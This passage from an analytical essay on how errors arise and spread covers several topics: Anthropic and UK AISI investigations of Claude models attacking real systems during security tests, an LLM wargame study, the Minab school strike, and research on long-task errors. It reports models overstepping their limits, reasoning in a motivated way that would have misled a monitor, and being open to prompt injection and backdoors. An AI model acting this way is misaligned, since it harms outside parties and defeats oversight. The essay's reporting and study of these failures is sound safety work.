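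A low gain can be the right choice. If the vehicle is parked and the sensor's errors are random, a gain of 0.01 eventually reduces the typical error to about 7% of that of a single reading, compared with 58% for a gain of 0.5. Many filters calculate the gain from how uncertain the estimate and the sensor are. There, a gain of 0.01 amounts to treating the estimate as about ten times more precise than a reading. That is reasonable until the vehicle drives off, when correct readings keep arriving but barely change the estimate, which makes this an orientation error.

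### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Researchers can measure how much evidence changes a language model's conclusions, even though the model has no gain setting to look up. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional setting. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

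In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it was on the real internet, but during the run this evidence hardly changed its assessment of the situation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run without the surrounding text, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly did so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the remaining 27%.

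Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, with or without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from following its original plan. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

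The model's wrong picture of its situation was only part of the problem. In some interviews during the replays, Mythos 5 said there was some chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. It stopped or cut back in 7% of these cases, and in 56% it retracted that statement and said that everything was certainly simulated. A 10% chance of attacking a stranger's computers is a good reason to stop, so continuing was wrong even if the model's stated estimate was correct. Anthropic calls this *recklessness* and uses a separate term, *biased reasoning*, for the slanted reading of the evidence.

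The errors of two other models in the incidents fit more clearly into orientation. Claude Opus 4.7 had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time, wrongly, that it had permission to access the company's system. It acted against the target in 69% of replays without more evidence that the company was real and in 67% with it. Correcting its belief about permission had a larger effect. A notice forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction lowered it to zero.

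An unreleased research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that they were not. Later in the run it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. When the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time.

The replays also show that a correction can fade quickly. When a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, the model stopped in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% after one turn of its own activity and to 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". It looks somewhat like the sunk cost fallacy, although a model's tendency to continue the pattern in its text may have little to do with regret over wasted effort. Summaries could also change the model's behavior abruptly. Mythos 5 almost never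 acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems just before a summary replaced the run's history for the second time, but it did so about 40% of the time just afterwards.

These replays start partway through a run, so some of the bad behaviour may come from the model continuing what the record already contains. The percentages therefore do not measure how often a fresh run would go wrong.

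### When the answer changes and the action does not

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026, this time with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get harmful code into a software project that a stranger maintained. In August, UK AISI could not yet tell to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

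To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack. They edited the summary the model was working from, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who had no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with software simulating the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

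Once about four edits had added facts to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was outside the task. But it kept attacking, and with all 16 edits it did so in every replay. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays.

This looks like a decision error, since the model could describe the situation correctly and still did the wrong thing. Another possible explanation is that the model interpreted the evidence afresh when asked a direct question but relied on an earlier interpretation during the long task, since a language model keeps no separate picture to guide both its answers and its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of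 the training. In either case, better information about the target would not have been enough to prevent the error.

A plain statement of reality stopped the upload in Anthropic's replays but did not stop the attack in the institute's. The tasks differed, and Anthropic put the statement in the latest result, while the institute put its edits in a summary of earlier work. Because Mythos 5 stopped following reminders so quickly, position may explain part of the difference, though nobody has tested this directly.

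Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI in the exercise because the maintainer's project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have moved the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

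These errors consistently favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes favour the opposite one. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore call the pattern "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, the model's goal influenced its picture of the situation, and orientation and decision are less separate than the two questions suggest. Such a picture can also mislead others. Anthropic found that a monitoring program that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed an incident involving the model, because the reasoning led the program to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

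Other models had similar problems to a lesser degree. In a further test with 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it usually stated, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The low rates of newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct and may have behaved better as a result.

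### The same crisis in three regions

A model's training data might also bias its picture of a situation depending on where events take place. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested this by simulating the same air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each simulation, one language model played all six unnamed countries, and each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30 on each of 14 turns. The study ran 90 simulations, ten for each combination of region and model. The "dual-use" targets in the table serve both civilians and armies, such as bridges and power stations.

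| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about 67% | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about 17% | 14.77 |

The region had no statistically detectable effect on strikes on civilian targets, but it had some effect on dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, as it did in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. For civilian targets, the choice of model mattered more than the region, although only the difference in the number of strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable.

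The simulation results are weak evidence that regional bias is absent, because ten simulations per combination can reveal only large differences. The countries were also unnamed, which was meant to isolate the effect of the region but excluded any prejudice a model might have about a particular country.

The strikes on civilians are a different kind of error from regional bias. The list of actions labelled its targets with terms such as "refugee camp" or "civilian hospital", so a model that chose one had not misidentified it. The paper describes its subject as the decision phase, and its simulation left out the uncertain information that makes orientation difficult in a real war.

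The absolute numbers depend heavily on the design. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, five of them on civilian targets, which may have encouraged violence. The study also had no human players for comparison. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, but these figures come from a rough estimate for each type of target, based on three past attacks. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

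### Planted content and unreliable parts

So far, the errors have mostly been accidental. Raghavan and Schneier consider what happens when someone causes them on purpose, and go through the cycle stage by stage:

- *Observe:* An attacker tampers with what the system takes in. A sticker can fool image-recognition software, and a piece of text can fool a language model.
- *Orient:* An attacker corrupts the training data or the text that the model is working from, or hides a behaviour in the model that a certain phrase will set off later.
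- *Decide:* Training rewards the wrong thing, or an attacker changes the model so that it prefers malicious sources.
- *Act:* An attacker alters the output or gets the model to misuse a tool. The tool carries out the request on the assumption that the earlier stages worked.

Raghavan and Schneier list *prompt injection*, the planting of text that a model treats as a command, under observation. By the two questions above, it belongs at least as much to orientation, because the model may read every word on a web page correctly and still mistake them for an instruction from its user. They explain that a language model processes instructions and data as the same kind of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts have authority. Preventing a model from inventing facts would therefore not be enough, because it could interpret planted text accurately and still do what the attacker wants. Summarizing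 the conversation doesn't solve the problem either, since the summary may include the planted instructions.

They conclude that an AI agent can be only two of "fast, smart, secure". An agent that reads the open web and acts immediately is fast and smart, but has no time to verify what it reads. One that waits for people to check every source is smart and secure, but slow. A program that accepts only prices from one trusted exchange can be fast and secure, but can do very little.

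The trilemma is a useful warning, though the essay doesn't prove it. It is also too absolute, because all three qualities come in degrees. In the clinic example, one lookup in the health ministry's list would have changed the decision and taken far less time than checking every source.

A system can be more reliable than its parts, at least when the parts' errors are accidental. If three checkers each misjudge one case in ten, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. Raghavan and Schneier write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations", but a reader objects in a comment beneath the essay that this would rule out any reliable system made of people. The reader points out that in many countries we can rely fairly well on shops, hospitals and governments.

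The objection is much weaker if the errors are not independent. If all three checkers consult the same outdated database, they will tend to be wrong together, and the vote adds little. An attacker can also cause this by looking for a text that fools all three. Three copies of the same language model are especially poor protection, because a text that fools one will probably fool the others. A second medical opinion is likewise more useful when the doctor examines the patient instead of rereading the first doctor's notes.

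## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in south-eastern Iran. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the official US target database still listed it as military. Staff had reviewed the site several times over the years without correcting the entry.

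The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account rests mostly on officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. But it is fairly clear that the missiles were American. Iranian state media showed fragments of a Tomahawk cruise missile from the site, and ProPublica notes that the United States is the only party to the war known to possess Tomahawks. A preliminary military inquiry in March found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. President Trump blamed Iran at first, and about four months later still said he did not think it was "us". Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, told Congress in May only that the strike "correlated" with a US one.

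The casualty figures differ. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also gives 157 dead and 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Early Iranian figures were higher. Some accounts of state media reports give 168 dead in total, while others give 168 children and 14 adults. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) traces the common figure of 175 to Iran's ambassador to the UN. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter from 25 senators to the Pentagon repeated that figure in July, although the prosecutor of Minab County had lowered the official Iranian total from 168 to 156, including a fetus, in April. Airwars checked the prosecutor's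 list against independent sources, so a total close to 157 is much more likely than 175.

### How a correct record became wrong

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The New York Times' review also found that watchtowers near the building were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The coloured walls were visible from space by 2018, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Airwars. Reuters also found a local business listing for the school and a school website with dozens of photographs of the pupils.

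Whoever first classified the building as military was probably right. The entry became wrong when the building's use changed, and the only way to discover this was to look at the site again. By the time of the strike, the entry had been wrong for about ten years, so a few more hours of planning alone would not have helped.

Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reports that Cooper has said the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (IRGC refers to the Revolutionary Guard). This may explain why the United States attacked the compound, but not why it attacked the school. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had passed CENTCOM a code that labelled the school building itself as military. The error was therefore specific to one building, and correct information about the base next door would not have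 fixed it.

The planners used seven-year-old images, according to a New York Times finding cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, when the painted walls had been visible for at least a year. Newer images would have helped, but a careful look at the old ones might have been enough.

### The note that stayed in another system

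In 2019, one analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders, much like the health ministry's list in the clinic example.

According to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report, the 1980s database MIDB still depends heavily on manual data entry. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Old data were already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

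Analysts reviewed the Minab site several more times after 2019. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon in July that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Nobody has said publicly what those analysts looked at. If they compared the entry only with other copies of the same data, the reviews added no evidence but made the entry look more recently confirmed. Kaine also asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting a concern about a target. If there was none, recording the change in the tool may have been all the analyst could do.

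A link between the two systems would have shown the note to every later reviewer. A rule making one person responsible for transferring such notes between them might have done the same. More time alone would not have been enough, since the note had already existed for about seven years.

The Pentagon also keeps a *no-strike list* of protected sites such as schools and hospitals, which could have stopped the strike without any change to the target database. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the office that worked on updating the list, and the work stopped. Wes Bryant, who had led a branch of that office, told the Associated Press for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that staff already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The problem therefore predated the cuts, which removed people who were trying to fix it.

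### The warnings about old intelligence

The software for developing targets also contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, which did not depend on anyone finding the analyst's note. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

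On this account, part of the failure was an error of decision. The commanders had reason to think that their picture might be wrong and acted on it regardless, which resembles what Anthropic called recklessness in its models. (CNN's sources don't say whether any commander considered the warning about this particular site.)

Haste also did its most obvious damage at this stage. Suppose 300 of 1,000 planned targets carried a warning and an analyst needed four hours to recheck each one. Thirty analysts could finish those 1,200 hours of work in a 40-hour week. The real numbers are not public, but the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. With numbers like these, the command could have kept its start date by assigning enough people to the checks.

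Those people may have been hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. He still sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A later start would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to recheck the targets.

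### What Maven added

CENTCOM planned many of its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Albergotti (2026) describes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Staff plan a strike in one program by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. The program can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and help work out the fuel and munitions for an attack. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

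In a March statement reported by DefenseScoop, Cooper said that AI tools cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, and that people always make the final decisions. The pace of the war was high, with 5,500 American strikes in the first 11 days by Harding's count in *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

Sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the school site among its recommended targets on the first day. EconoTimes, summarizing Bloomberg's story, reports that military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility at that point. The error therefore existed before Maven made its recommendation, but a reader could easily mistake that recommendation for independent evidence when it only repeated the old label.

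Some CENTCOM staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab record. Bloomberg reported this in September, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration.

Such an expectation can do a lot of harm. Suppose one target record in ten is out of date, and the staff believe the software flags nine in ten of the outdated records and none of the current ones. When 1,000 records come through without a flag, the staff will expect about 11 to be out of date. If the software doesn't check for age at all, the true number is about 100.

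Bloomberg reported that staff expected a flag that never came, but CNN reported that the targeting software raised warnings that commanders ignored. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program, or if they were seen only by people who didn't work in Maven. Somebody who saw only Maven's list might then have taken the absence of a flag as clearance. The published accounts don't settle this, and the remedy depends on it. If no warning reached the staff, the software needs better checks. If commanders dismissed the warnings, better checks may not help, because commanders may dismiss the additional warnings too.

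### The last review

The base in Minab was a *deliberate target*, which planners choose in advance from a list built up over decades and scrutinised by military lawyers. Albergotti's sources say reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for image-recognition software to compare older and newer satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask, because they would have had to notice an anomaly before requesting the comparison that could reveal it.

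Another check, target vetting, tests the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unknown whether that review included vetting.

Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. One person could not have examined every target at the pace of the first day.

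A slower final review could have caught the error if the reviewers had looked outside the military's own files. Finding the school in a business listing might have taken a few minutes. Spending more time on the same database entry would not have exposed the error, because the entry listed the building as military.

### The morning of the strike and the weeks after it

Saturday is a school day in Iran. According to the Associated Press reconstruction, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 in the morning, and the school's staff then started telephoning parents to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that all schools would close. A teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. The second missile hit a prayer room where staff had moved some of the children for protection. Airwars counts at least two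 missiles, while some Iranian and American accounts give three.

As far as anyone has reported, the weapons worked as intended. CENTCOM officers had derived the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, and the missiles flew to them. A live picture of the schoolyard would probably have shown children and arriving parents, so a final look might have stopped the attack. A delay would also have saved lives, but only by luck, because two hours later most of the children would probably have been at home. The missiles would then have destroyed a nearly empty school that was still listed in the database as a military building.

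The military learned fairly quickly what it had hit. It normally assesses a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its target, and analysts finished them within a week. By then they had indications that the United States was responsible, and evidence was emerging that old intelligence was part of the cause. One of CNN's sources, quoted by The New Arab, said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

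But a week is a long feedback delay in a fast war. At Harding's average of 500 strikes a day, CENTCOM would have carried out about 3,500 strikes in that time. Nobody has published how many of those relied on equally old records, or whether anyone used the first findings to recheck the remaining targets.

In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources say that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. They also say that CENTCOM had "locked down" what the inquiry learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. The sources suspect that leaders wanted to avoid embarrassment, because a DIA assessment in 2025 had contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official told CNN that nobody had ordered the third stage because an independent investigation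 was meant to replace it.

The official's explanation is plausible. An investigation into who was at fault can take months without endangering anyone, but a review to find other outdated targets is needed while the strikes are still going on.

### The dispute over AI's role

Within days, people suspected AI, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had just quarrelled publicly over the use of Claude. Albergotti rejected that explanation in an article in March. The article's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs to prepare target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in more information than human-led systems, and that even an internet search could have revealed the school.

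Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said overreliance on AI was one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence and imagery and the staff cuts. They said some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. This sounds like automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault for the strike.

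These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how the record came to be wrong, and later reports about the 2019 note support them. Bloomberg's sources explain why people trusted the record on the day of the strike. Palantir's statement may describe its duties accurately, but it doesn't help much if users believed Maven was doing the checking.

The claim that AI might have caught the error is harder to judge. An AI system was in use and, if Bloomberg's sources are right, it recommended the site. But nobody seems to have used Maven to search public sources for schools. A program with that task and access to the web would have had a good chance of finding this one. Whether AI targeting is safer overall is much less certain. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of military AI in American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that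 it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, though the rise could have had other causes.

The United States might well have hit the school without Maven. The site had been in the target database for years, and staff working by hand from the same entry would have had the same wrong label. The best counterargument is that CENTCOM could hardly have prepared 1,000 targets for a single day without the software, and with a shorter list it might have left this site off or examined it longer. The inquiry could help to settle the question by publishing what Maven displayed about the site, who saw it and for how long.

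David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Nobody has reported otherwise, but the approval does not show how much of the interpretation that person had done. Lawfare argues that the problem is not whether AI was part of the process. That seems right about the origin of the error, but it is less convincing about the approval if staff did relax their own checks because they trusted the software.

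### The inquiries and the changes to targeting

After the preliminary inquiry, Cooper commissioned a fuller investigation under an officer from outside CENTCOM. The officer submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM kept it. A US official told CNN that the delay occurred because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections, and by 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date. The Associated Press contrasts this with the American strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, for which the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

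The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That criticism applies even if everyone involved believed the building was military, because the law requires an attacker to check.

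CENTCOM has meanwhile worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information to the targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

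A check against public information would probably have caught the Minab error, because the school had a website and a business listing. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so if it flags a school, the entry stays wrong until a person changes it. Until then, anyone who uses the database through another program will see a military building. The usefulness of the new flags also depends on how commanders respond to them. CNN's sources say that the planners of the first strikes already had warnings about old intelligence, and that commanders bypassed those warnings to save time.

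## How an error spreads through later steps and other agents

The outdated label on the school in Minab passed from the target database into the missiles' coordinates. An error *propagates* like this when later steps, other agents or later cycles reuse it, or when unconnected systems pick it up through market prices or shared data. It can grow (*amplification*) or shrink (*attenuation*) as it spreads.

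### The argument that long tasks must fail

If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The number of steps it can complete at a given success rate is

length = ln(success rate) ÷ ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 690 at 99.9% and 6,900 at 99.99%. A gain that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore make a task ten times longer feasible, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For the premises of the calculation they cite a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which included a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before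 it.)

The argument has two premises:

- The chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before.
- Nothing repairs an error, so a single one ruins the task.

Neither is safe. Suppose errors average one per 100 steps but come in bursts of ten. Bursts then average one per 1,000 steps, and about 90% of 100-step tasks have no errors. If errors make further errors more likely, a few runs can go very badly even when the average error rate is low.

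### What repair changes, and when it comes too late

Repair makes a larger difference. Suppose a coding agent introduces an error at 1% of steps, but also runs tests that give it a 20% chance per step of finding and fixing an existing error. If x is the probability that its program is currently wrong, then

next x = 0.8x + 0.01(1 − x).

The chance that the program is wrong settles where repairs balance new errors, at x = 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.2), or about 5%. The program is therefore right 95% of the time after both 100 and 10,000 steps, whereas without repairs it would be right only 37% of the time after 100. Doubling the repair rate lowers the long-run value of x to 2.4%, exactly as halving the error rate does.

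The calculation describes the program's state, which can be wrong for a while without harming anyone. Over 100 steps, this agent spends four or five steps on average working from a wrong state. That hardly matters if each step edits a draft, but if each step sends a payment, an average of four or five payments go out on a wrong basis, and correcting the agent's records doesn't recover the money. The chance that none of the 100 payments is wrong is again 37%.

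The compounding argument is therefore a poor guide to tasks in which only the final result counts, but a fairly good one to tasks made of irreversible actions. Many tasks combine a long, reversible preparation with one irreversible action at the end, so the agent can keep checking before it acts. Ten more rounds of tests, with no new edits, would lower the chance of a remaining error from 5% to about 0.5%.

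### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

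Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the largest models were nearly perfect, so the length of the record had little effect on their accuracy. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Making the models larger did not reduce it. A plausible explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

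Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh each time. Telling models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the models that answered directly managed six at most.

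It is less certain that reasoning solves the problem outside arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents in more realistic tests. They judged that about 20% resembled self-conditioning in a test of general assistants, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household chores, though they admit that such judgments are subjective. Claude Mythos 5 reasons before it acts, but in Anthropic's replays it still tended to continue the plan already in its record.

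A system can also make very few errors yet be unable to correct them. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had a small model process 400 records in a row and number each one. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got a number wrong. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the false number. When Serval put a note with the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

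A long record without errors is therefore weak evidence that a system would recover from one. In the coding example, if the agent builds on its own mistakes and its repair rate falls from 20% to 2%, the program will be wrong 33% of the time in the long run instead of 5%. In Serval's test the repair came from a program that knew the true count, which fits Boyd's advice to check ideas against something outside them. But extra text can also cause errors. When Serval listed the record codes the model had already seen, to help it spot duplicates, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs.

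### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) addressed compounding errors in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* by making repair nearly certain at every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models of the time could solve it reliably only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, while solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575.

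The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each. A call contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. No call included the long history, so there was no list of old mistakes to imitate. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then

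chance of choosing the right move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

With p at 99.9%, taking a single answer per move would give almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. With a lead of two votes, about one move in a million would be wrong, and the chance of finishing would be 35%. A lead of three would reduce the errors to about one in a billion and raise the chance to 99.9%. The researchers required a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly. By the same formula, a puzzle of a billion moves would need a lead of only four.

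The formula assumes that the answers go wrong independently. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two answers were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Many of these answers were unusually long or badly formatted, so the system discarded all such answers instead of trying to repair them. This removed some of the shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds.

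Voting works here because the prompt gave a correct strategy and each position contained everything the next move required, so the mistakes were only slips. If the first position had placed a disk on the wrong peg, the three million or so answers would have agreed on moves for the wrong puzzle. Few tasks divide so neatly into small steps with exact answers. Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their running total and found only a marginal gain, perhaps because the model still had its earlier mistakes in its context.

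### How long the tasks have become

METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models on realistic tasks, mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In January 2026, METR had estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days, about six and a half months, from its whole series of models.

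These results are hard to reconcile with the pessimistic forecast. If the failure rate had stayed at its March 2025 level, a model would complete 27 hours of work with probability 0.5²⁷, or about one in 134 million. The best public models now do it about half the time. Counting one minute of human work as one step, the rate of unrepaired errors has fallen from about one in 87 steps to about one in 2,300. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but no plausible correction would make the forecast accurate.

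The compounding argument still explains why a model with a 27-hour horizon isn't reliable for 27 hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks will complete 90% of tasks that take about four hours and 99% of tasks that take about 23 minutes. The 23-minute figure matters more when an agent can take irreversible actions unsupervised.

Progress is also less impressive where nobody can check the work quickly. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that models get better at tasks they can practise with automatic feedback. Another may be that a coding agent can repair its mistakes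 when a test fails, but has no similar test to reveal a weak philosophical judgment.

### When one agent's error becomes everyone's

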